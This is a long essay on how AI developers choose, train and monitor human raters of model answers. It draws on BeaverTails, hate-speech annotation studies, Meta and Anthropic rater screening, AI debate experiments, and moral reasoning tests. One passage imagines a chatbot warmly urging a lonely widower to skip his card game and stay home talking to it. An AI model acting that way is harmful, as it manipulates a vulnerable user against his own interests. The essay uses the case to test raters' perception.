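The tester has to choose which facts to plant, and her moral views affect that choice. She will plant a secret kept from a brother rather than an unusual number of commas because she thinks secrets matter. A tester with a narrower idea of harm might leave out the brother, and her test would not measure whether candidates would have thought of him. Food companies make similar choices when they train tasters to detect one taint and not another.

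A developer could reduce the influence of any one person's views by asking people who disagree about morals to contribute the facts. A lawyer for the elderly, a daughter who has cared for a parent at home and a libertarian who distrusts interference in families would each want a rater to notice different things about the same request. A candidate that noticed most of them would show delicacy by several standards. The candidate would still have to decide whether to help with the request, which the three contributors would probably disagree about.

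## Training, monitoring and removal after selection

Hume thought that delicacy improves with practice, so raters might become better judges on the job than their screening tests suggested. They might also just learn what the developer wants. Either way, they would agree with the developer's staff more often, so a rising agreement rate can't show which has happened.

### How raters and researchers came to agree in BeaverTails

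Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe such a rise in detail in *BeaverTails*. The Peking University team built a large set of provocative questions and model answers, with safety labels, for training models. The data vendor AIJet supplied 70 full-time raters from a pool of about 200 people. Each rater had scored at least 90% on a screening test marked against the researchers' answers.

The raters did not match that score in the work itself. At first, they judged in a single step whether each answer was safe and how it ranked against others. They soon disagreed with the researchers about what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question. They mainly disagreed about whether a false answer is also harmful, and how a model should discuss subjects such as gun control. The researchers rejected every batch from the first two weeks, and AIJet urgently asked to meet them in person.

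The team then split the task in two. Raters first checked each question and answer for 14 kinds of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm, and called the pair safe only if they found none. They then ranked the answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. This redesign raised agreement in quality tests by about 15%. AIJet also collected the raters' questions and discussed them with the researchers almost daily. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

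The raters had plenty of practice. The larger release of the dataset has about 334,000 safety labels, or nearly 4,800 per rater if they shared the work evenly. Someone who has checked thousands of answers against 14 questions can probably say what is wrong with a bad one, which is the kind of progress Hume described. The categories may also have taught raters what to look for. One covers "deceiving parents and relatives in non-illegal ways", which would give a rater reason to read the daughter's request about her father's house more carefully.

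The raters had less of what Hume called comparison, because one small model, Alpaca-7B, wrote all the answers in the first release. They judged those answers without seeing how much better an answer could be.

But the guidelines settled the main disputes by definition, not by pointing out something the raters had missed. A false answer was unsafe only if the error concerned personal safety, the law or morality, so raters had to mark an answer that invented a Ukrainian election as safe. Answers on political subjects were safe if they were neutral, but not if they expressed strong opinions. Raters could not have worked out these rules through practice, and another developer could reasonably have chosen different ones. Ji and colleagues say that the yes-or-no questions helped raters in "understanding our intentions".

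Part of the rise in the agreement rate may reflect what AIJet's own inspectors learned, because they had reviewed each batch before the researchers sampled it. In the larger release, raters agreed with one another on 82% of safety labels but on only 61% of harmlessness rankings, where guessing would give about 50%. The rankings left more to the raters' judgment than the safety labels, which the 14 categories defined closely.

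Ji and colleagues let raters flag safety labels they thought were wrong for the researchers to reconsider. The team also accepted batches at 90% agreement, partly because requiring 100% might have added more of the researchers' own biases to the data.

### Learning a definition without seeing more

Written instructions can raise agreement just as much without any practice. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table shows how often members of each group agreed, and their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

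| What the group received | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The third group's agreement was about 20 percentage points higher than that of the other groups after its members had read some rules, without months of training in recognizing hatred. Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply a belief that someone else has written down. In descriptive annotation, raters report their own beliefs. Both are legitimate, but high agreement under prescriptive guidelines mostly shows that raters can follow the guidelines.

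A definition can also change what people say they think. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, asked 56 people about 20 German tweets from the refugee crisis. Those who saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% among those who did not. The people who saw the rule did not agree with one another any more reliably, but each nearly always gave the same answer on whether a tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it. Ross and colleagues infer that they had partly adopted the definition as their own opinion, though some may only have wanted to seem consistent. A rater who works under a company's definitions for months could well come to hold them sincerely, and would then be conforming without knowing it.

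Experienced raters may also apply a label more often than beginners do. In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) studied moralizations in German texts, meaning passages that use moral values to support a demand. One example is the complaint that women still earn less than men even though the constitution guarantees equality, because it implies a demand for equal pay. Five people read 150 passages with the same detailed instructions. Two student assistants, who had worked on the project for a few months, marked 23–24% of the passages as moralizations. The other three, who had more than a year's experience, marked 38% on average.

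Becker and colleagues explain that the project's definition of moralizing is broader than the everyday one, so people mark more passages as they get to know it. If so, the experts may have noticed the same things as the students but counted more of them. Becker and colleagues also think that experts catch more of the implicit cases, which would be a gain in delicacy. They could test this by asking students to write down any implied demand before classifying the passage. Students who found the demand but didn't count it would differ from the experts only in their definition. The gap between experts and students may also not be due to experience at all, since the comparison involved only five people and one of the experts led the project.

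Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, trained 27 undergraduates for two months to sort Reddit comments by the categories of moral foundations theory. The training included lectures, readings, discussions and practice, and much of it was clearly learning definitions. The team used a revised version of the theory, which divides fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to merit). A student who had learned the older version would have put both under fairness without being any less perceptive.

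Early in the project, the students discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed their labels. But Trager and colleagues warn that too much emphasis on consistency "risks artificially inflating agreement" and hiding real differences in moral judgment. They told students to aim for consistency without ignoring their own beliefs. They then kept the five best performers, based on their commitment and how reliably they agreed with others. These policies conflict, because a student who followed the advice not to ignore her beliefs could have lost her place as a result. The team recorded the raters' politics and moral values and offers the data to other researchers, who can check how far these affected the labels.

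### How developers monitor raters

Once work begins, developers can check raters with planted questions, read their explanations and remove those who do badly. Academic researchers seldom report such checks. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how researchers use people to evaluate long texts written by models, found that only 22% of papers described any procedure for ensuring the quality of ratings, and 6% mentioned filtering out poor data, for example with attention checks.

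An attention check is a task that anyone who is reading will get right. In *ConVAWG* (2026), a project on simulated conversations about violence against women and girls, raters saw an on-screen instruction to flag a particular line. The researchers could exclude anyone who missed more than two of these checks.

Such a check measures effort but gives almost no information about judgment. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), 354 people rated news articles for several kinds of bias. Only five failed the attention check, and all five passed on a second try. Yet people who rated the same article under the same definition agreed only weakly (0.39, where 0 is again chance). Average ratings also varied with the definition of "linguistic bias" people used, from 2.97 to 3.77 on a six-point scale.

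Raters can easily spot attention checks and be careful only on those. A developer can avoid this by mixing in questions that look like ordinary work but have known answers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these questions must closely resemble normal tasks and have nearly certain answers. In experiments with paid workers, they found that such questions revealed raters' behavior better than traditional attention checks did.

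One of their models shows why certainty matters. Suppose a rater answers a share e of the questions carefully and guesses between two options on the rest. If careful raters choose the expected answer with probability p, her chance of matching it is

ep + (1 − e)/2.

If a rater who is always careful matches the expected answer 95% of the time, one who is careful half the time matches it 72.5% of the time. The developer can tell them apart with about 25 hidden questions, at an error rate of roughly 5%. On questions where careful people often disagree, the first rater might match only 60% of the time and the second 55%. The developer would then need about 1,000 questions for the same error rate.

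Hidden questions therefore work best when people are unlikely to disagree about the answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that comparisons between answers usually have no true label, because raters can legitimately prefer different answers. If a developer plants disputed questions and grades them by its staff's opinions, a careful rater who disagrees with the staff on a quarter of them will score about the same as someone who guesses on half. A developer could use a request for help with a murder to check whether raters are making an effort, but the daughter's letter would measure whether they share the staff's opinion.

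Hidden questions can also teach raters the answers. For *MultiProSE* (2025), a set of Arabic texts labeled for emotion and sentiment, researchers mixed 100 texts with known answers into each round of work and told raters when they got one wrong. This is a sensible way to train raters, but their later scores will partly show how well they have learned the answer key.

Developers can also ask raters to explain their ratings in writing and audit the explanations. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on what personal information AI agents should share, used a language model to score how specific each explanation was. People then reviewed the raters who gave many poor explanations and removed those whose work they confirmed was poor, along with all their ratings.

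### Effort and opinion in Community Alignment

Meta used several of these checks while leaving raters free to disagree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, collected in 2025 to study how people's preferences differ. It contains about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. Meta told raters to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and not to consider what the company might value.

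Every rater began with ten training tasks, some of which contained attention tests. In one test, the prompt asked for a school science essay, but only one of the answers was an essay. The others were a recipe, a joke and a text about a Mediterranean cruise. Raters who failed two attention tests were removed. Raters trained in groups of 500. A group could start the main work only after it had passed at least 85% of its attention tests and auditors had rated at least 85% of its sampled explanations as medium or high quality.

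During the main work, raters explained 28% of their choices. Meta removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in text or seemed to be using AI to write their explanations. In all, it removed more than 350 people for failing several checks. Unlike Meta's screening for Llama 2, these checks did not require raters to share the company's preferences.

An audit of raters' reasons can still become a check on their opinions, because the auditor has to decide which reasons are good. A rater who prefers the daughter's letter because "a family's business is its own" has given a real reason, but an auditor who disagrees might call it weak. Meta also required explanations in English so that it could audit every country. Some raters in Brazil or Italy may therefore have seemed careless when they were only struggling with the language.

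*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), a study in which people scored explanations of a model's predictions, used both kinds of filter. The researchers first excluded participants who didn't seem to be trying, because they had failed more than one attention check or had given every explanation the same score. They then dropped explanations on which the remaining participants' scores differed widely.

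### Separating better perception from conformity

If training improves perception, raters should also notice more in cases that the guidelines don't cover. Suppose a lonely widower tells a chatbot that he is thinking of giving up his weekly card game, and it warmly agrees that he would be happier staying at home to talk to it. The answer could harm him, but it doesn't clearly fit any of the 14 categories in BeaverTails. A developer could train a random half of a group of new raters, delay training for the rest, and then ask both halves what effect the answer might have on him. Trained raters who improved only on the listed harms have probably learned the list, but if they also noticed more about the widower, their perception has improved. The developer should ask for a description rather than a safety label, because a perceptive rater might correctly label the answer safe under the rules.

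Röttger and colleagues think gaps in guidelines are inevitable and raters fill them with personal judgment. But according to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), raters usually don't record which guideline they applied, so a developer can't easily tell when no guideline applied. Asking raters to name the guideline helps, though they may choose a label first and look for a rule afterward.

The procedure in *PrivacyAlign* suggests another test. Raters gave a verdict and a reason, then saw an AI-written summary of the information in each answer and could change their minds. A developer could track over several months how often raters' first explanations mentioned the important facts. If that rate rose, the raters would be noticing more by themselves. If a rater saw a fact she had missed and kept her verdict, that would show the oversight was not why she disagreed.

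A developer could also tell trained raters to put helpfulness first, as OpenAI did, and later tell them to put harmlessness first, as Meta did. A perceptive rater might then reverse her ranking of the two replies to the daughter, but she would still describe the father's situation the same way.

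## Tests of how a person reasons

A candidate can reach the expected verdict by careful thought or by guessing what the company wants. Rawls's tests of reasonableness concern how a person reaches a verdict, such as whether they look for reasons on both sides. To assess this, a tester has to read what candidates write or watch how they weigh other people's arguments.

### Choosing raters by their writing

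Anthropic chose its raters in 2022 mainly by how well they wrote. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes the work as open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn, the rater wrote a message, saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one, or the more harmful one if the task was to provoke bad behavior.

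Anthropic's team conjectured that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations would also judge the replies better. Reading writing samples was simpler than checking ratings. The team started with American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had the platform's "Master" qualification. About 20 of them had produced some 80% of the data, and the team assessed these people mainly on how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were. Those who did well joined a list of "select" workers whom Anthropic kept throughout the project. The team also lightly vetted people from Upwork, which brought the select group to about 30. Anthropic banned a few workers for very poor data but removed nobody for disagreeing with its researchers.

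The workers on Mechanical Turk were paid by the task, which rewarded quick conversations. Only the most productive workers were reviewed, so reviewers might never have read the dialogues of a slow, careful worker.

Anthropic measured agreement only afterward. On about 320 comparisons, its researchers and the raters chose the same reply about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with OpenAI's results, though they suspect the sample was unrepresentative. The figure does not refute the conjecture, mainly because it is an average for raters in general. Some of the disagreement was also probably about definitions, since Anthropic had largely let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. To test the conjecture, the team would have had to give good and bad writers the same replies and compare their choices, preferably on replies with a planted error.

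The team tried something close to this. Raters reviewed one another's conversations, and the team compared each rater's reviewing scores with the researchers' own view of the conversations that rater had written. The two measures agreed poorly, whereas one would expect a better match if good writers were also good judges. But the reviewing scores were doubtful, because choosing between replies got harder as conversations became more sophisticated, and raters who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. An agreement cutoff could therefore have removed the people whose writing Anthropic valued most. The conjecture remains untested, and the little evidence available is mildly against it.

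Raters who write well can still read carelessly. Raters were told in their instructions that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking on them.

### Choosing judges by their explanations

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) selected judges partly on the reasons they gave for their decisions. In the main experiment, two AI models argued for different answers to a question about a science fiction story, and a judge who could not read the story decided which was right. The team recruited 30 judges and trained them for a week on 24 questions, showing them the correct answer after each. In the second week, the judges answered 24 harder questions without being shown the correct answers, and explained every decision in writing.

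The team knew the correct answers but did not use them to select judges, because it wanted a method that would also work where nobody knows the truth. It removed judges in the bottom quarter for agreement with the consensus, and those whose explanations it had rated "low" for writing quality. Of the 30 judges, 21 remained. A quarter of 30 is seven or eight, so probably only one or two people were removed for weak explanations alone.

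Ranking the judges by how well they explained themselves gave much the same order as ranking them by how much they agreed with the others. When the team later checked accuracy, that ranking was also nearly the same as the one for agreement. This is better evidence for using writing as a sign of judgment than anything Anthropic published, although the test had only 24 questions.

It comes from reading comprehension, however, where the answer was in the story. The team had kept only questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. A judge who disagrees with the consensus on such questions has usually made a mistake, but a judge who disagrees about the daughter's letter about her father's house may not have. This procedure would have excluded a judge whose agreement was in the bottom quarter, even if the judge had given an excellent explanation.

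### What fluent writing can hide

The same experiments showed how persuasive writing can mislead. In one version, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. As Khan and colleagues made the advisers more persuasive, an AI judge became less accurate, but when two models argued against each other, more persuasive models made the judge more accurate. Someone marking a candidate's essay is like the judge with one adviser, because if the essay leaves out the brother, nobody is there to point it out.

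Anthropic's reward models made a similar mistake. A user had asked how American presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admitted that it didn't know. The other reply explained the system confidently but wrongly gave 270, the number needed to win, as the total number of electors. The reward models strongly preferred the confident reply. Anthropic's staff had written it as a test, whereas the models had trained only on replies written by AI, which may partly explain the error.

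Poor writing can also hide good judgment. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) argue in *DIT2* that people have little access to how they reach moral judgments, much as a three-year-old can speak grammatically without being able to state a rule of grammar. They also note that interviewers tend to hear their own theories. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's interviewees talked like Rawls, while Carol Gilligan's talked like feminists. If this is right, a written explanation partly reflects what the writer has read. A rater might sense that the daughter's request is manipulative but explain that judgment badly.

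Chatbots have made the problem much worse. When Anthropic chose its raters, ChatGPT did not yet exist, and a sophisticated message was probably the worker's own. Today a candidate can paste the daughter's request into a chatbot and get a fluent account of everyone's interests, including the brother's. The marker therefore learns very little about a candidate who takes the test at home. The same applies to OpenAI's writing test.

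A tester can avoid this problem by interviewing candidates in person and changing the case. After a candidate has said what she would do, the tester could tell her that the brother has known about the plan for a year, or that the father asked for the letter himself, and see whether she can explain what difference this makes. Prepared answers would not help much, and the interview would also test whether she reconsiders when she gets new evidence, as Rawls requires of a judge. Interviews would cost far more than a multiple-choice test, and two interviewers might mark the same conversation differently.

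Kohlberg faced this problem in his own research. He thought moral reasoning develops in six stages, from fear of punishment and self-interest, through loyalty and respect for law, to principles by which people can judge the law. His interviewers described a dilemma, asked people what the person in it should do and why, and then challenged them with counterarguments. Lind (2021) says in *Making Human Traits Visible, Objectively and Validly, through Experimentally Designed Questionnaires* that Kohlberg's team later dropped these challenges, presumably to make the scores more reliable. Lind thinks the interview then no longer tested an ability. Two well-known questionnaires are meant to measure moral reasoning without an interviewer.

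### The Moral Competence Test

Georg Lind, a German psychologist, began developing the Moral Competence Test in the late 1970s. People read about someone who has made a difficult decision and say whether they agree with it. They then rate arguments for and against the decision from −4 to +4. The test has two stories, each with six arguments per side, one for each of Kohlberg's stages, which makes 24 ratings.

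The score, called the C-score, is the share of the variation in a person's ratings that follows the stage of the arguments:

C = 100 × (variation between stages) / (total variation).

To measure variation, the tester subtracts the person's average rating from each rating, squares each difference and adds up the squares. To measure variation between stages, the tester first replaces each rating with the person's average for arguments of that stage.

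A small version with four arguments about the daughter's letter shows how this works. A good argument for writing it is that adults may settle their property without consulting everyone, and a poor one is that the daughter will complain if the model refuses. A good argument against writing it is that the father may not understand what he is signing, and a poor one is that the company could get into trouble. Suppose three candidates all think the model should write the letter.

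| Candidate | Good argument for | Poor argument for | Good argument against | Poor argument against | C-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates by quality | +3 | −1 | +3 | −1 | 100 |
| Rates by side | +3 | +3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Does some of both | +4 | +1 | +1 | −2 | 50 |

The last candidate's average rating is 1, and her total variation is 9 + 0 + 0 + 9, or 18. She gives the good arguments an average of 2.5 and the poor ones an average of −0.5. Both averages are 1.5 away from her overall average, so the variation explained by argument quality is 4 × 1.5², or 9, which is half the total.

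Lind calls the pattern behind a low score "rationalisation", because the person uses arguments to defend a decision she has already made. Someone with a high score uses arguments to examine her decision, which most people find very hard. The score doesn't depend on which decision the person favors, so two raters who disagree about the letter can both get 100. A test that marks verdicts against an answer key couldn't give both of them the top score. Of the tests described so far, this one comes closest to Rawls's idea of a judge who makes allowance for her own leanings.

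A candidate who gave both poor arguments +3 and both good ones −1 would also get a C-score of 100, because the formula measures only how consistently ratings follow the stages. Lind looks separately at which kinds of argument people prefer. He objects to tests that score answers against an outside standard, and scoring only consistency lets him avoid saying which arguments people ought to prefer. But he still needs Kohlberg's theory to sort the arguments into stages. A thoughtful person who ranks them on some other principle, such as how well each fits the facts of the case, could get a low score without being biased toward her own side.

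Lind, who designed the test, reports that all studies so far have clearly confirmed its validity. Such a perfect record is unusual in psychology, so it would be good to see researchers with no stake in the test confirm it. Faiciuc (2023) provides some independent support, finding that people's results were related to how impartial they were about saving a life, but asks for larger and more varied samples. A developer would also need to know whether people with high C-scores produce better ratings. The published screening procedures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta don't include Lind's test, so they provide no evidence on this.

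### The Defining Issues Test

The American psychologist James Rest developed the Defining Issues Test in the 1970s as a quicker alternative to Kohlberg's interview. In the original version, people read six dilemmas. For each one, they rate the importance of 12 considerations and then rank the top four. *About the DIT*, from the Center for the Study of Ethical Development, describes a dilemma in the later version in which a doctor is deciding whether to give a suffering patient an overdose of painkiller.

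The traditional score, the P score, measures how highly people rank principled considerations, meaning those from Kohlberg's top two stages. For the daughter's letter, a principled consideration might be whether someone who cannot understand a contract can consent to it, and a lower-stage one whether the brother would be angry. The top four choices are worth four, three, two and one points, in that order. If a person's first and third choices are principled, she gets six of the ten points for that story, or 60%. A newer score, N2, also measures how clearly the person's ratings separate principled considerations from self-interested ones.

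Some test items sound impressive but mean nothing. Researchers discard the answers of people who rank too many of them highly, since these people may be choosing whatever sounds clever. Developers could use similar items to find raters who are easily fooled by fluent nonsense.

Rest and colleagues summarize more than 400 published articles on the original test's validity.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
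| Education | Explains 30–50% of the variation in scores in mixed samples |
| Change during college | Large gains from first year to last (effect size 0.80) |
| Courses that discuss dilemmas | Moderate gains (0.41, compared with 0.09 in comparison groups) |
| Helpful conduct and professional decisions | Significant links with 32 of 47 measures |
| Political attitudes | Correlations typically between 0.40 and 0.60 |
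| Reliability | About 0.8, where 1 is the maximum |

The test's link with conduct is the most relevant here. If scores had no link with conduct, about two of the 47 measures should have reached significance by chance, though researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished. In one study of auditors, managers with high scores detected fraud more often than others when they had information about the client's integrity.

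The gains in college are harder to interpret, because students may be learning to reason better or learning which considerations educated people are supposed to mention. Some critics think the test mostly measures verbal ability, since gifted adolescents have outscored college freshmen four or five years older. Corcoran, O'Flaherty and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning*, combined 18 results on academic ability and found only a modest link with test scores (0.24), so the test probably measures something else as well.

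### Answering as a radical would

Kohlberg's theory implies that people cannot fake a high score, because they don't understand reasoning above their own level. Early experiments seemed to confirm this. In 1975, McGeorge asked people to "fake good" or "fake bad", and they could lower their scores but not raise them. Hau's *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test* reports the same result among Chinese junior high school students.

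Emler, Renwick and Malone reported in 1983 that conservatives could raise their scores by answering as a radical would. They evidently understood the principled considerations well enough to pick them out, but had not ranked them highly when answering for themselves. The researchers concluded that the test measures political attitudes rather than a level of reasoning. The instruction to "fake good" may have failed because it did not specify what the test's designers considered good.

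Two accounting researchers, Fisher and Sweeney, later obtained similar results. *DIT scores and political ideology* (Bean, Bernardi and Massey, 2001) describes their experiments. In the first, 112 students raised their scores when answering as an extreme liberal and lowered them when answering as an extreme conservative. In the second, some of the 221 students took the test normally, while others had to identify the statements designed to represent the highest level of moral judgment. Liberals scored well above conservatives under the normal instructions, but the gap disappeared among students asked to identify the highest-level statements.

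Bean and colleagues tried to repeat the first experiment with 98 students and found no significant difference between liberals and conservatives. Students who weren't liberal scored only slightly higher when answering as liberals. The team also objected that Fisher and Sweeney's seven-point political scale had only one point for moderates. This could have put people in the wrong political group, but it doesn't explain why people's scores rose when they answered as liberals. And with 98 students divided into several groups, a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

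Defenders of the test have a better reply, which is that its scores predict things that political views do not. Thoma (1999), in *What does the DIT measure?*, accepts that moral and political reasoning overlap but denies that political identity explains the scores. Rest and colleagues report that scores still predict the outcomes they list after researchers allow for political attitudes and verbal ability. Corcoran and colleagues' review found a very small link between scores and political orientation (−0.07 across 14 results). This is hard to reconcile with the correlations of 0.40 to 0.60 that Rest and colleagues reported, unless scores are much more closely tied to opinions on particular issues than to a general political label.

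Han (2023), in *Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test across different genders, political, and religious affiliations*, checked individual items for bias using responses to a short version of the test from more than 1,400 students at a university in the southern United States. Among students with the same overall level of reasoning, he found no item that meaningfully favored Democrats, Republicans or any religious group. This method can find an item that is more biased than the rest. But if every item favored liberals equally, their overall scores would rise too, and the method would not detect the bias.

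The replies make it unlikely that the test measures only politics. But a developer that rejected low scorers would be assuming that they cannot reason about principles, and the replies do not show this. Some low scorers may understand the principles but think something else is more important.

The P score also conflicts with Rawls's rule against defining competent judges by the principles they accept, because it rewards people for ranking one family of considerations above the others. *Moral Maturity or Rigid Ideology?*, an essay published by the National Association of Scholars, similarly objects that the test favors the general over the particular. Rest and colleagues do not regard this as a flaw, because they think principled reasoning is more advanced. That may be true, but it is a claim in moral philosophy that a rater could reasonably reject.

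### Why sympathetic knowledge is hard to test

Lind's test gives some evidence that a person can appreciate reasons on both sides and allow for her own leanings. An interview that challenges her views can show whether she reconsiders them. Rest's test shows which considerations she thinks are important, a smaller part of what Rawls required.

Both questionnaires supply the considerations in advance. A rater who would never have thought of the father's memory can still recognize its importance when she reads about it in item seven. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, regard testing by recognition as an advantage because people understand more than they can produce, just as it is easier to pick out an old telephone number from a list than to recall it. This argument works well for a test of understanding, but a rater who reads the daughter's request gets no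 list and has to think of the considerations herself. Rest treated moral sensitivity, which includes noticing that something is at stake, as a separate ability from moral judgment. Psychologists have built other tests for it, and Jennifer Jordan has reviewed them.

Rest and colleagues also concede that Kohlberg's approach suits questions about laws and institutions better than questions about how people treat one another face to face. They say people admire loyalty and devoted care in personal relationships, but impartiality in public life. The letter about the house involves the law, but a rater mostly needs to understand what is happening within a family. Gilligan had objected that Kohlberg's scoring undervalues care for particular people. Her further claim that it puts women at a disadvantage has less support, since at least one large comparison found that women score higher than men on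 Rest's test. *The moral justification scale* is designed to measure care and justice separately, and its care scores are moderately reliable (0.75). They show that a person gives weight to caring reasons, but she could still misunderstand the person she cares about.

To test sympathetic knowledge, a tester has to find out what an interest means to the people who have it and compare that with what the candidate believes. The tester could interview thirty older people whose children have asked for their homes, then have candidates predict their answers, such as whether they minded most about the money, where they would live, or a quarrel between their children. Candidates who predicted the answers well without a chatbot would have shown knowledge that neither fluent writing nor a taste for principles can replace.

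Even this test would cover only one interest, and a rater may meet hundreds in a month. Its results would be averages, and this father might feel differently from most of the thirty. Rawls also required equal care for every interest, but a person can predict an old man's fears accurately without caring about them, as a skilled swindler does. The people whose interests are easiest to overlook are often the hardest to interview. A man with advanced memory loss may be unable to say whether a candidate has understood him, so the tester would have to ask his relatives, who may have their own interest in the house.

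## Credentials and specialist data vendors

A developer that finds judgment hard to test can rely on credentials or experience instead. A degree, a license or ten years in a profession shows that examiners or employers once approved of a candidate's work. Specialist data vendors now recruit people on this basis, often to write the rubrics that AI judges use to score answers.

### How vendors find and choose people

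Mercor, one of the best-known vendors, began in 2023 as a recruitment platform that used an AI interviewer to match foreign engineers with technology companies. It switched to supplying professionals to produce training data because so many AI developers asked for them. By August 2026, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each on average.

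The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a report that 凤凰网 published in Chinese. One was Katya, the unemployed writer whose two projects for Mercor resembled old and new kinds of rating work. She had answered a LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. The link led to a Mercor page where she was supposed to turn on her camera and talk to an AI interviewer named Melvin. She took it for a scam and closed the page, but she did the interview when Mercor invited her to apply some weeks later. Melvin had a male voice and no face, and its questions seemed to be based on her résumé. She received a job offer a few weeks later.

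Questions about a résumé can help show whether a candidate did the work she lists, but not how she would weigh a forgetful father's interests against his daughter's. Nothing in Katya's account suggests that Melvin asked about a case like that. An AI interviewer could ask about one and change the details halfway through. It could do this with thousands of candidates at much less cost than human interviewers. Somebody would still have to decide which answers deserve a high mark, and a candidate at home might have a second chatbot open off camera.

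Vendors advertise their workers' credentials. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with college degrees, master's degrees or doctorates, a group that could include any graduate. Surge AI mentions lawyers who have argued before the Supreme Court, senior McKinsey consultants and musicians with platinum records. Vendors also recruit chefs, archivists, private detectives, police sergeants and teachers, and one advertisement was for an expert in the humor of North American teenagers. Fortune (2026) says Mercor's business challenges the assumption that AI cannot acquire human judgment.

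Such variety could be useful for moral questions. A police sergeant who has investigated fraud against old people would probably notice things in the daughter's request that a computer scientist would miss. But her experience helps only if the vendor gives her that request. When Katya rated chatbot conversations, many seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing English, which had little to do with her background in journalism and marketing.

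Pay varies widely. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for specialists such as lawyers and investment bankers.

At the other end of the scale, AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a median wage of $15 an hour among 160 American data workers surveyed, 87% of whom said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. A union helped run the survey, so dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to answer it.

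Even well-paid specialists may not have time to use what they know. Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed at Mercor said that as a project went on, the demands grew while the time limits and pay shrank. A retail expert first had eight hours per task, then five, then three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked chatbots how to write questions that would defeat a chatbot. Vendors forbid using chatbots this way because they are selling verified human expertise. The retail expert had that expertise, but the client got work partly done by a chatbot.

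### Why a license means more in medicine than in ethics

A medical license is good evidence of competence because doctors' mistakes often come to light. If a pathologist wrongly calls a tumor harmless, the patient gets sicker and another doctor finds out why. The patient's family doesn't need to know any pathology to see that something went wrong. Over many years, medical schools learn from such failures what to teach and examiners learn what to ask, so passing the examinations is somewhat correlated with being right. A licensing board can also remove a doctor who keeps making mistakes.

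Lawyers' mistakes come to light in a similar way, although other lawyers do much of the checking. If a court refuses to enforce a badly drafted contract, the client knows she has lost her money. For the daughter's letter, a law license would be good evidence that a rater knows when a property transfer is invalid because the owner didn't understand it. It would be much weaker evidence that she can judge whether an AI model should help with a transfer that is legal but unkind.

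Suppose a moral philosopher advises that the model should write the letter, and the father loses his home. Even then, people can disagree about whether the advice was wrong. A defender might say that the father had a right to give his house away, even unwisely. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's predictions by looking out of the window, but to check a moral expert's verdicts, people have to use their own moral judgment on the same questions. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has argued that this lack of an independent check makes moral experts hard to identify.

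### The argument over moral experts

Peter Singer made a case for moral expertise in 1972, when many philosophers denied having any special claim to moral knowledge. He argued that to reach a sound moral view, a person has to gather facts, decide which ones matter, weigh them and watch for her own bias. Moral philosophers are trained in argument, understand moral concepts and can think about such questions full time, so Singer concluded that it would be surprising if they were no better at this than other people. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, goes further, arguing that nobody can be a moral expert without knowing moral theory.

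Some evidence supports Singer on the skills. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) cites one study in which philosophers did unusually well on arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers, and another in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than schoolteachers did. A philosophy degree also differs from a test with an answer key, because a good examiner will give high marks to two essays that reach opposite conclusions.

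In 2007, Cholbi described what he called the credentials problem. Moral experts don't need another expert's advice, and the people who do need it know too little to tell whether it is right, so they can't tell who the experts are. The first half is less serious for a developer than for a person seeking advice, since even a team of moral experts would need help to judge 30,000 answers. The second half applies fully, because staff who aren't experts can't confirm that a philosopher's rankings are good. If they test her against their own answers, they measure only how often she agrees with them.

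A partial solution is to look at what a candidate can point out to others, like the outsized hand in Windsor's example of the painting. A staff member who had missed the word "before" in the daughter's request could check it once a candidate pointed it out. A candidate who repeatedly pointed out details the staff had missed would show better perception than theirs, and they would not have to trust her degree. But she could not show in the same way that she was right about how much the secrecy matters.

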